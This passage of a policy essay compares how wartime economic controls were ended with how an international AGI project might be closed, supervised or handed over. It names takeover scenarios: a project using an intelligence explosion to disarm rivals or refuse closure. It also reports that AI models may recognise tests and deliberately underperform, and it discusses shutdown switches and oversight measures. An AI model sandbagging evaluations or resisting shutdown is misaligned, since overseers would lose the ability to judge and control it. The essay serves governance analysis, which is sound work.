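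Expiring laws and angry voters also helped end economic controls. Truman lifted price ceilings on meat three weeks before an election, and Congress let price control lapse in 1953 while the Korean War was still going on. An AGI project that took people's jobs or kept useful AI services to itself would make many enemies, whereas few people notice the power to rank military orders by priority.

### How an AGI project might differ

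In 1945 the government could reduce war production because the war was won. Building AGI might instead strengthen the case for keeping the agency. The people in charge would have a system they did not fully understand, and rivals who might be months behind. They could sincerely argue that the dangerous period had only just begun, and no event comparable to a surrender would prove them wrong.

The project might also stop depending on staff who wanted to go home. When a wartime chemist's contract ended, he returned to teaching and the experiments stopped. If AI did most of the research, it could continue after the human staff left. The project might also not need Congress's money for long, because it could sell AI services. Forethought's version would pay its members a share of the profits, which would give them a reason to keep it open.

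The agency's main asset would be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips could run the system, so selling the weights to the highest bidder could be extremely dangerous. The government no longer had the Geneva steel works after selling the plant to United States Steel, but an agency that handed over its weights could keep a copy, and outsiders would find it hard to check that it had deleted every copy.

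Finally, the project might be able to refuse to close. In Forethought's account, the project's board would decide whose instructions and values the AI should follow. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, in what is often called an intelligence explosion, the project might soon have far better technology than the rest of the world combined. It could build an army, disarm other countries or prevent anyone else from catching up. It might still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice".

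The wartime agencies all needed public cooperation. The US Office of Price Administration, for example, could not get ranchers to sell their cattle, because its power depended on millions of people complying. An AGI project might not need that cooperation.

How much we can learn from the wartime record therefore depends largely on how AI develops. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be, how long it would last or how far one project could manage it alone. If progress is gradual and competitors stay close, an AGI project would be a large government programme with unusual technology, and the history of such programmes is a fair guide. If one project pulls far ahead within months, we can infer little from that history about what would happen next. Hadshar and Davidson think that good oversight and rules for sharing technology could make such a lead very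 unlikely.

The project could also resist closure without using force. In 1944 the armed services supplied most of the figures that officials used to judge whether war controls were still necessary. An AGI project's staff could know far more than their supervisors about what its systems could do and how close its rivals were. They might persuade their supervisors to keep the project open year after year, with warnings that might be right.

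### Expiry dates, judges, successors and money

The Korean War price controls are good evidence for setting an expiry date. They had their own date, so Congress could let them lapse without losing the power to prioritize military orders. An AGI project's authority would need a separate date for the same reason. If the same law also covered something the country could not do without, such as the defence of computer networks, Congress would probably renew everything together.

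A known end date could also cause trouble before it arrives. In 1946 sellers held back goods because they expected price ceilings to end. Companies and governments that expected a ban on outside AI development to end might likewise stockpile chips and prepare in secret. The date would have no effect if the project had become strong enough to ignore the law.

Someone outside the government should decide when an emergency is over. In Britain, ministers made that decision for identity cards, and they put it off for more than six years after the war. The United States tried a better arrangement in 1946 with the Price Decontrol Board, which could overrule the price office's refusal to lift a price ceiling.

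The expert committee in Forethought's treaty would have a harder job than the Decontrol Board, which could check the prices of goods such as beef. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI models may recognize when they are being tested and deliberately do badly. A committee that relied on such tests might wrongly conclude that AGI was still years away. She also says the project may have recruited many of the AI companies' staff, which would leave fewer independent experts to serve on any outside body.

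Another possibility is to set the trigger in advance. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a proposal under which the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, while countries drafted treaties. A month is very short, given that Congress took seven weeks to pass the Defense Production Act during a war and the Intelsat talks took more than two years to produce an agreed text.

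Naming a successor works best when the law also limits what the successor may do. Truman gave the military the research office's remaining powers solely to finish closing the office, but he let the War Production Board's successor keep using the Board's controls. A legal limit might do little to restrain an AGI project's successor, because whoever received the weights could do everything the project had done.

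Forethought proposes dividing the model weights among the project's founding members. If the technology allows it, each would hold an encrypted part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the whole. This would make it harder for the United States to take over after building AGI. But the project would have to unlock a model somewhere to use it, and half of its computing power would be in the United States. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. This would keep its lead smaller and leave less to hand over at the end, but more organisations would have dangerous technology to protect.

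Congress used a spending law to set the deadline for closing the Office of Temporary Controls in 1947. An AGI project with its own income could survive such a law, so Hadshar and Davidson mention restricting its right to make money, along with its right to lobby or invest in the media.

Outside control over computers might be more effective than control over money. Forethought wants switches that the leaders of every founding country could use to shut down the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to cut the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. It may therefore be hard to protect a project from theft without weakening its supervisors' control over it.

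### If supervision has to be permanent

All of this assumes that the project should end. Many people who worry about AGI think some authority will always have to monitor it, because a single dangerous system could do irreversible harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for permanent international bodies and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as an existing example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft terms that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. If the danger lasts, closing the only body that could detect a secret project would be reckless. Britain's Ministry of Food lasted ten years after the war, and few people would say it should have closed while food was still scarce.

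This is a good reason to keep inspectors, but a weaker reason to keep the organisation that builds AGI. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Governments could separate building AGI from inspecting it at the start. The two jobs might still overlap, because inspectors might need very capable AI of their own to check everyone else's.

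Legislators could also pass a new law to create a permanent inspectorate, instead of basing it on powers left over from the emergency. Before letting an AGI project keep any power, they could ask, as the Marquess of Reading did about identity cards, whether anyone would have dared to introduce that power in ordinary times.
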